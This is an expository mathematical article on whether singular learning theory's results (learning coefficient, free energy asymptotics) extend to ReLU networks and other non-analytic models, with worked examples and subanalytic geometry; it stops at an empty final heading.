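# Singular learning theory beyond analytic models: ReLU networks, non-analytic losses and unrealizable truths

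## What does singular learning theory prove, and under which assumptions?

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s, uses algebraic geometry to describe how Bayesian learning behaves as data accumulate. It deals with models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions, so the best settings form a whole set, often with crossings or cusps, rather than a single point. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks as examples. Classical large-sample formulas treat the posterior distribution as a narrow bell curve around one point, which is wrong for these models.

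Some machine-learning researchers now use the learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, to measure how complex a trained network is. Many of these networks have an activation function with a kink. Watanabe's theorems assume real analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point, and a function with a kink is not analytic. How much of the theory still holds for these networks depends on how the proof uses the assumption.

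### Models, losses and ReLU networks

A statistical model is a family of probability densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W of d-dimensional vectors. The data X1, …, Xn are independent draws from an unknown true distribution q(x). By Bayes' rule, a prior density φ(w) on W gives a posterior density proportional to φ(w) times the likelihood p(X1|w)⋯p(Xn|w). The tempered posterior uses the likelihood raised to a power β, called the inverse temperature. Ordinary Bayesian inference sets β = 1, and smaller values spread the posterior further from the best parameters.

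The loss of a parameter is L(w) = −E[log p(X|w)], and L_n(w) is the corresponding average over the n samples. Let w0 be a parameter with the smallest loss. The function

K(w) = L(w) − L(w0)

is never negative, and its zeros make up the optimal set W0. K is also the mean of the log likelihood ratio f(x,w) = log p(x|w0) − log p(x|w), and much of the proof is about f rather than K. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, q is realizable, and K(w) equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Watanabe calls q regular for the model if W0 is a single point and the matrix of second derivatives of K there is positive definite, so that K looks like a bowl. Every other case is singular.

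A ReLU network consists of stacked layers of units. Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and outputs max(z, 0). *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) turns such a network into a statistical model by adding Gaussian noise to its output. If the truth has the same form, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's function and the true one.

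Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network function unchanged, because max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0). Because of this rescaling symmetry, any optimal parameter at which the unit has a nonzero weight lies on a curve of parameters along which K is constant. For feedforward ReLU networks with a realizable truth, Murfet and colleagues found that the matrix of second derivatives of K is degenerate at every point of W0, so these models are never regular.

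### The two theorems

The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ p(X1|w)⋯p(Xn|w) φ(w) dw,

minus the log of the marginal likelihood. Bayesian model selection prefers the model with the lower free energy. The Bayes generalization error G_n is about prediction: averaging p(x|w) over the posterior gives a predictive distribution, and G_n is the expected log loss of that distribution on a new data point, minus L(w0).

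Watanabe's first main result is an asymptotic formula for the free energy:

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The last term stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. He proved a version for expected values and realizable truths in 2001, the version for the random variable F_n in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and an extension to some unrealizable truths in 2010. The second main result gives the expected Bayes generalization error:

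E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n).

Here λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. Both depend on the model, the truth and the prior together.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the free energy formula has the same leading terms as Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter. In a singular model, the penalty can be far smaller. According to *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), λ is a rational number no larger than d/2, and m is an integer between 1 and d. Murfet and colleagues therefore interpret 2λ as the effective number of parameters, though it need not be an integer.

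The two results are close relatives. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes, the expected log loss of the predictive distribution is exactly E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n]. Subtracting the free energy formula at n from the formula at n + 1 gives L(w0) + λ/n to leading order. That is a good way to remember the result, but it isn't a proof, since the bounded remainder could change by more than λ/n between one sample size and the next. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, derives the error directly, for any inverse temperature β, and obtains

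((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n,

where the "singular fluctuation" ν comes from the posterior variance of the log likelihood. At β = 1 the ν cancels and λ/n remains.

The λ/n law holds for the predictive distribution, which averages over the whole posterior. For a single parameter chosen by maximum likelihood, the expected error is C/n, where C is the expected maximum of a certain random process. Murfet and colleagues say that C generally exceeds λ in singular models. Neither theorem is about the parameter that gradient descent finds.

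### What λ and m measure

Let V(t) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < t, the near-optimal volume. For analytic K and small t,

V(t) ~ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1),

and this law defines λ and m. A small λ means that near-optimal parameters take up a lot of room. Ignoring the randomness of the data, the marginal likelihood is, up to a factor that doesn't involve λ, the integral of e^(−nK(w)) against the prior. The integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. So the integral is V(1/n) up to a constant factor, and −log V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

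The same two numbers come out of the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when z has positive real part, and for analytic K the function extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles. The largest pole is at −λ and has order m. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024) credits Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko with the theorem that the volume, zeta function and integral all give the same pair (λ, m).

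A two-parameter example shows all of this by hand. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean √2·w1w2, the truth has mean 0, and the prior is uniform on the square where w1 and w2 both lie between −1 and 1. Then K = w1² w2², and W0 is the cross formed by the two axes. The condition K < t means |w1w2| < √t. By symmetry it is enough to look at the unit square, where the region below the hyperbola w1w2 = s has area s + s log(1/s). Setting s = √t,

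V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)).

The leading term is ½ t^(1/2) log(1/t), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At t = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square counts as near-optimal, compared with about 0.008% for the regular loss w1² + w2².

The zeta function gives the same result. It is the square of the integral of w^(2z) from 0 to 1, so ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at z = −1/2.

To get from volume to free energy, differentiate V. The prior density of parameters at the level K = t is ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t). Weight it by e^(−nt), integrate over t, and substitute t = s/n:

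∫ e^(−nK) φ dw ≈ ¼ n^(−1/2) ∫ e^(−s) s^(−1/2) (log n − log s) ds ≈ (√π/4) · (log n)/√n.

The negative logarithm is ½ log n − log log n plus a constant, as the theorem predicts. With a million samples, and ignoring constants, the complexity penalty is about 4.3, compared with 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters.

The pair (λ, m) can also describe a single point. The local learning coefficient at w is the learning coefficient of a small neighbourhood of w, and the global λ is the smallest local value over W0. On the cross, every point has local coefficient 1/2, but only the centre has multiplicity 2. The share of near-optimal volume close to the centre therefore tends to 1 as t shrinks, but only logarithmically.

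### The proof in four steps

Two things stand in the way of a direct calculation, as Watanabe explains in his 2022 review. K has no quadratic approximation near a singular point of W0, so nobody can simply read off the volume. And the data replace K by a random function K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0), whose deviation from K is awkward near W0. One would like to write

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · A_n(w)

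with a well-behaved random function A_n. On W0, however, A_n takes the form 0/0.

This problem occurs even in a regular model. Suppose the model is normal in the plane with mean √2·w and the true distribution has mean 0, so that K = |w|² and f = |w|² − √2 w·x. Then f/√K = |w| − √2 (w/|w|)·x, and its limit at w = 0 depends on the direction of approach. Polar coordinates remove the problem because they make direction a separate coordinate. The proof uses a similar change of coordinates for arbitrary singularities.

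**Resolving K.** Hironaka's resolution theorem of 1964 supplies a change of variables w = g(u), built from finitely many coordinate patches, such that in each patch

K(g(u)) = u1^(2k1) ⋯ ud^(2kd) = u^(2k),

while the prior density times the Jacobian of g becomes b(u)|u1^h1 ⋯ ud^hd| with b positive. The exponents give the learning coefficient: λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches and coordinates, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. Watanabe works through a small neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Four patches are enough. In one of them the substitution c = ab(bv − 1), with v as the new third coordinate, turns K into a²b⁴(v² + 1) with Jacobian |ab²|. The coordinate b then gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, which turns out to be the minimum. This three-parameter model has λ = 3/4, where a regular one would have 3/2.

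**Factoring the log likelihood ratio.** In the new coordinates Watanabe writes

f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x,u),

with u^k the square root of the monomial for K, up to sign, and a(x,u) a function whose size stays bounded in mean square. The argument is division of power series. He assumes that the mean of f² is at most a constant times K, hence at most a constant times u^(2k). If the series for f lacked one of the factors u_j^(k_j), the mean of f² would shrink too slowly near u_j = 0. In the cross example no change of variables is necessary: f = w1w2(w1w2 − √2 x), so a = w1w2 − √2 x.

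**Controlling the random part.** With the factor u^k taken out, the random function becomes

nK_n(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n(u) = n^(−1/2) Σ (u^k − a(X_i, u)) is an ordinary normalized sum with mean zero. The difficulty of 0/0 has gone. Empirical process theory, which extends the central limit theorem from single sums to whole functions, shows that ξ_n converges in distribution to a Gaussian process, on W0 as well as away from it. In the cross example ξ_n doesn't depend on u at all and is simply a normal variable with variance 2.

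Parameters with K above n^(−r), for some r below 1/2, contribute negligibly to the integral, because there nK is at least n^(1−r) and the noise is only of order √n. Near W0, Watanabe groups the points u by the value t/n of u^(2k). The prior weight at that value is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) t^(λ−1). The powers of n and log n factor out, leaving an integral of exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) that converges in distribution to a random variable. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy formula, whose O_p(1) term is minus the log of the remaining integral.

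Watanabe shows by the same calculation that, for a tempered posterior with β = 1/log n, the posterior average of nL_n(w) is nL_n(w0) + λ log n, up to an error of order √(log n). Samples from this posterior therefore provide information about λ even when the truth is unknown.

### The assumptions, and where the proof needs them

The four "Fundamental Conditions" in the 2012 paper correspond closely to Definitions 6.1 and 6.3 of the 2009 book, together with the variance condition that Watanabe added for unrealizable truths. He also assumes that L attains its minimum on W and that all optimal parameters give the same density.

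The parameter set W must be compact (closed and bounded), have a nonempty interior, and be defined by finitely many analytic inequalities π_j(w) ≥ 0. In the resolution step, compactness keeps the number of coordinate patches finite, and analytic boundaries let one change of variables straighten the edge of W along with K. Watanabe also uses compactness to control the maximum of the random process over W and, in the integration step, to bound K from above. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* adds that one needs to assume compactness only when the optimal set is not already compact. Without this assumption, problems can arise, as in Gaussian mixtures, where the log likelihood ratio then grows like log log n. ReLU networks need the assumption because the rescaling factor c can go to infinity along W0.

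*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) relaxes the compactness assumption in an experiment with a tanh network. It uses a normal prior, whose support is unbounded, on the grounds that a large compact set contains essentially all of the prior's mass.

The prior must factor as φ = φ1φ2, with φ1 ≥ 0 analytic and φ2 > 0 infinitely differentiable. The resolution step uses this assumption too. The change of variables turns φ1 into part of the monomial |u^h|, while φ2 goes into the factor b(u), which does not affect λ. Since φ1 may vanish, the prior can affect λ. Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at the singularities, gives λ ≥ d/2 in singular models, so they lose their usual advantage over regular models. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) restates the book's conditions with both factors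 strictly positive, which is more restrictive than the condition in Watanabe's papers.

Next comes the bound behind the factorization. There must be constants ε, c > 0 such that

E[f(X,w)] ≥ c E[f(X,w)²] whenever K(w) ≤ ε.

This is relatively finite variance. Troiani and Murfet ask for it on all of W, which amounts to the same thing when W is compact and the second moment of f is bounded there. The condition holds automatically if the truth is realizable, since K is then close to half the mean of f² near W0, and it also holds if the truth is regular. When the truth is neither, it may fail, and the generalization error can then follow a law other than λ/n. Resolution of K alone can't replace the condition: Watanabe remarks that a(x,u) exists only because both are in place. (His 2010 paper works with a close variant that he calls renormalizability.)

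The remaining condition is analyticity. Watanabe requires the log likelihood ratio f to define an analytic map w ↦ f(·,w) from an open set containing W into L^s(q), the space of functions of x whose absolute value raised to the power s has a finite mean under q. This means that near every parameter w*, f has an expansion in powers of w − w* whose coefficients are functions of x in L^s(q), and the series converges in the norm of that space. The 2012 paper assumes s ≥ 6, the 2010 paper on cross-validation assumes s ≥ 8, and Troiani and Murfet state the free energy theorem for s ≥ 2. They also spell out the books' requirements that the expansion extend to complex parameters near W and that the largest value of |f(x,w)| over that complex neighbourhood, as a function of x, lie in L^s(q).

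Three of the steps use this condition. The resolution requires K to be analytic, which is shown by averaging f over x. The factorization divides the power series of f, so f must have one. The limit theorem for ξ_n relies on a(x,u) being a regular function of u with enough finite moments.

Analyticity of K alone is therefore not enough to prove the theorems about F_n and G_n by this method. It gives the resolution, the volume law, the numbers λ and m, and the asymptotics of the integral of e^(−nK), which involves no data. But this method of proof also needs the factorization of f and the convergence of ξ_n, which analyticity of K does not give. Watanabe remarks in the 2022 review that the same theory holds when K is an analytic function times a positive one. That loosens the condition on K, but a proof would still need a substitute for the power series of f.

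K can be analytic even when f is not, because averaging over x can smooth out kinks. For example, the mean of |x − w| over a normally distributed x is an analytic function of w. But for each fixed x, |x − w| has a kink at w = x, and as a map from w into L^s(q) with s ≥ 2, it has no second derivative.

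## Where does the loss of a ReLU network fail to be analytic?

For a fixed input x, the output max(w·x + b, 0) of a ReLU unit has a kink at every parameter where w·x + b = 0, and so does the loss on that example. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) say in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* that the standard theory does not apply to ReLU networks for this reason. But averaging over the inputs makes K smoother than the loss on any one example, as with the mean of |x − w|.

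Take a single unit with output max(x − b, 0), where only the shift b can vary, and let the truth be max(x, 0). At x = 1, the squared error is b² for b between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger b. Its slope drops from 2 to 0 at b = 1, which creates a corner. At x = 2, the corner is at b = 2. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, only a negligible share of them have their corner at any given b, so the loss averaged over that distribution has no corner. The training loss L_n averages over finitely many examples, so it keeps all their corners, but each one shrinks like 1/n.

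### The minimal counterexample

Averaging doesn't remove every trace of the kinks. Murfet and colleagues show this with the shifted ReLU above and inputs spread uniformly over [−N, N]. Since K is half the mean squared error,

4N·K(b) = ∫ (max(x − b, 0) − max(x, 0))² dx, with x running from −N to N.

Suppose first that 0 ≤ b ≤ N. For x between 0 and b, only the true unit is active and the squared error is x², which integrates to b³/3. For x between b and N, both units are active and the squared error is b², which integrates to b²(N − b). Now suppose −N ≤ b ≤ 0. For x between b and 0, only the model's unit is active, which contributes |b|³/3, and the inputs from 0 to N contribute b²N. So

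4N·K(b) = b²N − (2/3)b³ for b ≥ 0, and b²N − (1/3)b³ for b ≤ 0.

At b = 0 both formulas have value 0, slope 0 and second derivative 2N. The third derivative is −4 on the right and −2 on the left. K is therefore twice continuously differentiable (C²) but not three times (C³), so it cannot be analytic. The single formula b²N − ½b³ − (1/6)|b|³ covers both sides, and only its last term is non-analytic.

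The |b|³ term comes from the inputs between the two kinks, where only one unit is active. These inputs fill an interval of length |b|, and the squared error on them is of order b². The ends of the input range do not cause the term. For any input density q that is continuous and positive at 0, the third derivative of K jumps by q(0) at b = 0, so K would still not be analytic if the inputs were normally distributed.

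The jump occurs at the optimal parameter, b = 0, and K is analytic at every other b strictly between −N and N. A model that reproduces the truth usually has its kinks where the truth has them, so analyticity tends to fail on W0, where the theory needs a power series.

The learning coefficient is nevertheless easy to find. Near b = 0 the quadratic term dominates, and solving K(b) = t on both sides shows that the interval where K < t has length

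4√t + 2t/(3N) + …

With a prior density that is constant near 0, V(t) is proportional to this length, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as in a regular model with one parameter. The kink affects only the second term. If K were analytic with a quadratic minimum, the expansion would contain only the powers t^(1/2), t^(3/2) and so on, with no term in t. Murfet and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, one shouldn't talk about the RLCT of a ReLU network, since K need not be analytic. The exponent of V(t) still makes sense in this example, but the example doesn't show whether V(t) always follows a power law.

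### Gaussian inputs

The same thing happens with several inputs, where there is a closed formula. Let x be a standard normal vector in two or more dimensions, and take two ReLU units without biases, whose incoming weight vectors w and v form an angle θ between 0 and π. Then

E[max(w·x, 0) max(v·x, 0)] = (|w||v|/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

*Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (2017) credits this formula to Cho and Saul (2009). In *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, Arjevani and Field (2020) derive it by rotating both vectors into a plane and integrating in polar coordinates over the wedge where both units are active. Expanding the square in K gives a sum of such terms for any network with one hidden layer and no biases. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) uses this expansion for networks whose outgoing weights are also trainable.

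Let the model be a single unit with weights w and the truth a unit with weights v, both with outgoing weight 1. The formula then gives

K(w) = ¼|w − v|² − (|w||v|/2π)(sin θ − θ cos θ).

The first term is quadratic and therefore analytic. The second is not analytic at w = v, because sin θ − θ cos θ is close to θ³/3 for small angles, and θ is unsigned, so it falls to zero and rises again as w turns past v. As before, the cubic term comes from inputs that activate only one of the two units. These inputs make up a fraction θ/π of the total, and their squared error is of order θ².

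For two vectors of length 1 that are 0.1 radians apart, the second term is about 2% of the first, and this percentage goes to zero as the angle does. K therefore lies between two constant multiples of |w − v|² near v, and λ is half the number of weights, as in a regular model.

For networks with several units, Arjevani and Field show that K is analytic wherever none of the model's weight vectors is parallel or opposite to another or to one of the truth's. K is C² wherever all of the model's weight vectors are nonzero, but typically not C³ where vectors align in one of these ways. The exceptional parameters have total volume zero, so K is analytic almost everywhere, but they include the optimal parameter at which the model's vectors equal the truth's.

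*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) uses Gaussian inputs partly because a distribution with infinite support has no boundary effects. The uniform example has one at b = N, where the unit's kink leaves the range of the data and the second derivative of 4N·K jumps from −2N to 0.

### Zero incoming weights

Averaging over inputs smooths K because the kinks lie at different parameters for different inputs. This fails at the point where a unit's incoming weights and bias are all zero, because w·x + b = 0 there for every x, so the unit's kinks for all inputs pass through that point.

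In the Gaussian example with one unit, K is shaped like a cone near w = 0. Its slope is −|v|/2 in the direction of v, −|v|/(2π) at right angles to v, and 0 in the direction opposite to v. A differentiable function has slopes of equal size and opposite sign in opposite directions, so K has no gradient at w = 0.

That point isn't optimal, since the truth needs an active unit. But if the model has more units than the truth, some optimal parameters do have zero incoming weights. Suppose that the model is max(w1x, 0) + max(w2x, 0), the truth is max(x, 0), and the single input x is distributed symmetrically around 0. Near (w1, w2) = (0, 1), and up to a constant factor,

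K = (w1 + w2 − 1)² for w1 ≥ 0, and w1² + (w2 − 1)² for w1 ≤ 0.

On the line w1 = 0, the derivative of K with respect to w1 is 2(w2 − 1) from the right and 0 from the left. These agree only at w2 = 1, so K has a gradient at the optimal point but not at the points just above and below it.

In this example, W0 is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Along the line w1 + w2 = 1, K is zero when w1 is between 0 and 1, and equals 2w1² when w1 is negative. K is therefore not analytic, because an analytic function of one variable that vanishes on an interval also vanishes beyond it. The learning coefficient is still 1/2, since for small t the parameters with K < t form a strip of width proportional to √t around the segment.

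Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2021), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, cover every case of a network with one input and one hidden layer when the inputs are uniform on an interval and the truth is a straight line. They prove that the expected squared error has a gradient at every parameter that reproduces the truth. Elsewhere, the error's smoothness in the parameters of one hidden unit depends on where that unit's kink lies, as the following table shows.

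| Hidden unit | Expected loss as a function of the unit's parameters |
|---|---|
| Kink outside the interval, unit off on all inputs | Analytic, and constant in the incoming weight and bias |
| Kink outside the interval, unit on for all inputs | Analytic |
| Kink inside the interval | C² |
| Kink at an end of the interval | C¹ (once continuously differentiable) |
| Incoming weight and bias zero, outgoing weight nonzero | Continuous, may have no gradient |

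### Inputs with finitely many values

If the inputs take only finitely many values, K is a finite sum, so averaging over the inputs no longer smooths it. K is then a polynomial on each of finitely many pieces of parameter space. The pieces meet at parameters for which some input lies on the kink of some unit.

A discrete input distribution can make K smoother or less smooth at the optimum than a continuous one, depending on where the inputs lie. In the shifted ReLU example, if x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, then K(b) = b²/4 for all b between −1 and 1. This is analytic around the optimum b = 0, although K has a corner at b = 1. If x can also be 0, K gains a multiple of max(−b, 0)², and its second derivative jumps at b = 0. K is then less smooth there than it was with uniform inputs. λ is 1/2 in both discrete cases.

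### Dead units

In all these examples, an analytic model could have had the same learning coefficient. Dead units, which output zero on every possible input, change this. If an analytic function on a connected region is zero on a nonempty open subset, it is zero on the whole region. So if K is analytic and not identically zero on a connected parameter set, W0 has no interior. For a ReLU network, K can be zero on an open set and positive elsewhere, because a small change to a dead unit's weights usually leaves it dead.

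Take the network a·max(x − b, 0) with inputs uniform on [0, 1], and let the truth be zero. For b between 0 and 1,

K(a, b) = ½a² ∫ (x − b)² dx = a²(1 − b)³/6, with x running from b to 1.

For b ≥ 1 the unit is dead and K = 0, whatever the value of a. (For negative b the unit is active on all inputs and K = a²(1 − 3b + 3b²)/6.) Let the prior be uniform over a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2. Half of this rectangle belongs to the dead region. Adding the near-optimal parameters with b < 1 gives

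V(t) = ½ + (3/2)(6t)^(1/3) − (6t)^(1/2) for t ≤ 1/6.

As t goes to zero, V(t) tends to 1/2 instead of 0. It therefore scales as t⁰, which gives λ = 0 and m = 1. The integral of e^(−nK) over the prior never falls below 1/2, so the complexity penalty never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, for any number of samples. In a regular model with two parameters, the penalty grows like log n.

This K is no rougher than the earlier ones. At b = 1 it is C² with a jump in the third derivative, as in the shifted ReLU example. If the input density and all its derivatives fell to zero at x = 1, K would be infinitely differentiable at b = 1 but would still be zero for every larger b. So λ depends on the open set of zeros in this example, and we can't detect that set by counting derivatives.

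The zeta function gives a different answer here. For z with positive real part, K^z is zero throughout the dead region, so that region contributes nothing to the integral. The other half of the rectangle gives

ζ(z) = ½ · 6^(−z) / ((2z + 1)(3z + 1)),

whose largest pole is at −1/3. For analytic K, the pole and the volume always give the same λ. Here they don't, and the volume is the one that gives the right penalty. The 1/3 describes how fast the remaining near-optimal volume shrinks, most of which lies close to b = 1. There K contains the cube of the distance to the dead region, with no quadratic term to dominate it.

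The learning coefficient λ is exactly zero only if the truth leaves every parameter free. If the network also has an output bias c and the truth is still zero, then K = ½c² in the dead region, which depends on c but not on a or b, so λ = 1/2.

Cheridito and colleagues show that dead units also create flat regions at parameters that are not optimal. When inputs are nonnegative and the truth is a line with nonzero slope, the loss has local minima that are not global. At each of these minima, every hidden unit is dead or on the border of being dead, and the network outputs the best constant. If every unit is strictly dead, the loss near the minimum is a quadratic function of the output bias alone, even though a network with H hidden units has 3H + 1 parameters. With K measured from the loss at that minimum, the local learning coefficient is therefore 1/2 for every H, so a small coefficient doesn't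 show that a network has learned anything.

How easily a unit can die depends on its layer. In the first hidden layer, a unit with nonzero incoming weights is always active for some inputs if the inputs are Gaussian, but it can be dead if they are bounded or nonnegative. Later layers receive only the nonnegative outputs of other ReLU units, so a unit there with negative incoming weights and a negative bias is dead for any input distribution. Nagayasu and Watanabe use this to construct large sets of optimal parameters in networks that are deeper than the truth requires, as a step towards bounding the free energy.

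### Other components that break analyticity

Several other common components are continuous but have kinks, which make a network non-analytic. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope s instead of setting them to zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several outputs, and clipping cuts values off at fixed limits.

Two other components also break continuity. In top-k expert routing, a router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input to the k with the highest scores. A small change in the router's weights can send an input to a different expert, making the output jump. Quantization rounds numbers to a fixed grid, so the result jumps whenever a number crosses the midpoint between two adjacent grid values.

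| Component | Loss on one example | K when inputs have a continuous distribution | Free parameters on an open set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Kinks | Continuous | Yes, in dead units |
| Leaky ReLU (0 < s < 1) | Kinks | Continuous | No dead units |
| Max-pooling over copies of one unit | Kinks | Continuous | Not because of the pooling |
| Clipping | Kinks | Continuous | Yes, if a unit is at its limit on all inputs |
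| Top-k routing | Jumps | Continuous, except where experts tie on many inputs at once | Yes, in experts that receive no inputs |
| Rounded activations | Jumps | Usually continuous | Yes, if the rounded value never changes |
| Rounded weights | Jumps | Jumps | Yes, everywhere between the jumps |

For leaky ReLU, Arjevani and Field give a version of the Gaussian formula. With one unit in the model and one in the truth, it yields

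K(w) = ((1 + s²)/4)|w − v|² − ((1 − s)²|w||v|/2π)(sin θ − θ cos θ).

The cubic term remains for every s other than 1, so a leaky ReLU doesn't make K analytic. But the unit never switches off completely, which rules out the kind of flat region found above. Similarly, Cheridito and colleagues find that non-global local minima disappear when they replace ReLU with leaky ReLU.

If a network rounds its activations, the jumps occur at different parameters for different inputs, so averaging over inputs usually makes K continuous, as it does for routing. If it rounds its weights, the jumps occur at the same parameters for every input, and averaging can't remove them. K is then constant on small boxes in the space of unrounded weights. If one of these boxes is optimal and the prior gives it positive probability, V(t) tends to a positive constant and λ = 0, even when the network has no dead units.

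## Does the volume of near-optimal parameters still follow a power law?

Calculating V(t) by hand for the shifted ReLU, the duplicated unit and the dead unit gives a power law each time, if t⁰ counts as a power. When K is analytic, Hironaka's theorem guarantees such a law. For losses with kinks, subanalytic geometry provides a guarantee. It studies sets defined by finitely many analytic inequalities, and the projections of such sets. These sets may have corners and edges, but they can't oscillate infinitely often.

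### Semialgebraic and globally subanalytic sets

A set in R^n is semialgebraic if it is a finite union of pieces, each described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A function is semialgebraic if its graph is. The ReLU function max(z, 0) is semialgebraic because its graph consists of y = z for z > 0 and y = 0 for z ≤ 0. Sums, products and compositions of semialgebraic functions are semialgebraic, so the output of a ReLU network is a semialgebraic function of its inputs and weights together.

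Replacing the polynomials with analytic functions gives a larger class. *On subanalytic geometry* (Valette, 2025) calls a set semi-analytic if finitely many analytic equations and inequalities describe it near every point of R^n, including points outside the set. The graph of sin(1/x) for x between 0 and 1 is not semi-analytic, because the condition fails near the vertical axis, although the function is analytic where it is defined. A set is globally semi-analytic if its image under the map x ↦ x/√(1 + |x|²) is semi-analytic. This map sends R^n into a bounded region, so the condition also controls the set's behaviour at infinity. Globally subanalytic sets are the projections of globally semi-analytic ones, and a function is globally subanalytic if its graph is.

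Two facts make it easy to recognize functions outside the class. First, for each globally subanalytic set, a single number bounds how many connected pieces its intersection with any line or plane can have, a fact Lion and Rolin used in 1998. Second, by Puiseux's lemma, a globally subanalytic function of one variable t > 0 is, near t = 0, a convergent series in powers of t^(1/p) for some whole number p, with at most finitely many negative powers.

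| Function | Semialgebraic? | Globally subanalytic? |
|---|---|---|
| max(x, 0) on the whole line | Yes | Yes |
| sin x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 | No | Yes |
| sin x on the whole line | No | No, its graph crosses the axis infinitely often |
| log x for 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | No | Yes |
| log x for x > 0 | No | No, it grows more slowly than any power of 1/x near 0 |
| e^(−1/x) for 0 < x < 1 | No | No, it falls faster than any power of x near 0 |

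The class of globally subanalytic sets is closed under unions, intersections and projections, and sums, products and compositions of globally subanalytic functions are also globally subanalytic. Gabrielov proved that the class is closed under complements too, which is much harder. Logicians call a family of sets with these closure properties an o-minimal structure if its members on the line are finite unions of points and intervals, and the globally subanalytic sets form one.

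### Cells instead of a resolution

The preparation theorem does for these functions roughly what resolution of singularities does for analytic ones. Let f be a globally subanalytic function of several variables x and one more variable y. In the form that Cluckers and Miller (2009), in *Stability under Integration of Sums of Products of Real Globally Subanalytic Functions and Their Logarithms*, use, the theorem cuts the domain into finitely many cells. On each cell of full dimension,

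f(x, y) = a(x) · |y − θ(x)|^r · u(x, y),

where r is a rational number, a and θ are globally subanalytic, and u is a unit, meaning that |u| stays between two positive constants. Applying the theorem again to a(x), and then to the remaining variables one at a time, turns f into a monomial in shifted coordinates times a unit. According to Valette, Parusiński first proved the theorem with Hironaka's techniques, and Lion and Rolin later found a proof modelled on that of Puiseux's lemma. Hironaka's rectilinearization theorem, which straightens subanalytic sets by changes of variables, is closely related.

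For example, f = y² − x³ vanishes on a cusp. For x > 0 it factors as (y − x^(3/2))(y + x^(3/2)). Near the upper branch, where |y − x^(3/2)| < x^(3/2)/2, the second factor is x^(3/2) · u, with u between 3/2 and 5/2. So the shift is θ(x) = x^(3/2), and f = x^(3/2) · (y − x^(3/2)) · u.

The shifts preserve volume, so there is no Jacobian to keep track of, unlike in Hironaka's theorem. In exchange, the cells aren't boxes, and their shape can change the exponent of V(t). Loi and Pham (2021), in *Bounds for Volumes of Sub-level Sets of Polynomials and Applications*, give the example K = x²y²(x² + y²) on the unit square. In the half where y < x, K equals x⁴y² times the unit 1 + y²/x², which lies between 1 and 2. On the whole square, the condition x⁴y² < t would give the exponent 1/4. But on the triangle, the condition y < √t/x² only matters where x > t^(1/6), and the area is

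½ t^(1/3) + √t (t^(−1/6) − 1) = (3/2) t^(1/3) − t^(1/2).

The unit changes this by at most a constant factor, so the exponent is 1/3.

### Integrals and logarithms

Even a semialgebraic function can have an integral that is not globally subanalytic. For example, the integral of 1/x from 1 to t is log t. Integrating globally subanalytic functions introduces only logarithms. In *Nature log-analytique du volume des sous-analytiques*, Comte, Lion and Rolin (2000) studied the volumes of sets in a globally subanalytic family. They proved that the volume, wherever it is finite, is a finite sum of products of globally subanalytic functions of the family's parameters and logarithms of such functions. They also proved that the parameters with finite volume form a globally subanalytic set.

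Cluckers and Miller call these sums of products constructible functions. They prove that integrating a constructible function over some of its variables gives a constructible function of the others. After preparation, the integrand on each cell expands into terms of the form y^r (log y)^k. Integrating such a term raises the power of the logarithm only if r = −1. For any other r, integration by parts removes the logarithms one at a time and leaves terms of the same form.

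Few classes of functions have such a theorem. *Definability of the Integrability Locus in Polynomially Bounded o-Minimal Structures* (2025) extends the result about finite volumes to every o-minimal structure in which no function of one variable grows faster than every power. Kaiser and Ruppert (2017) say in *Asymptotics of parameterized exponential integrals given by Brownian motion* that there is no general result on the form of the integrals for o-minimal structures.

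### The power law

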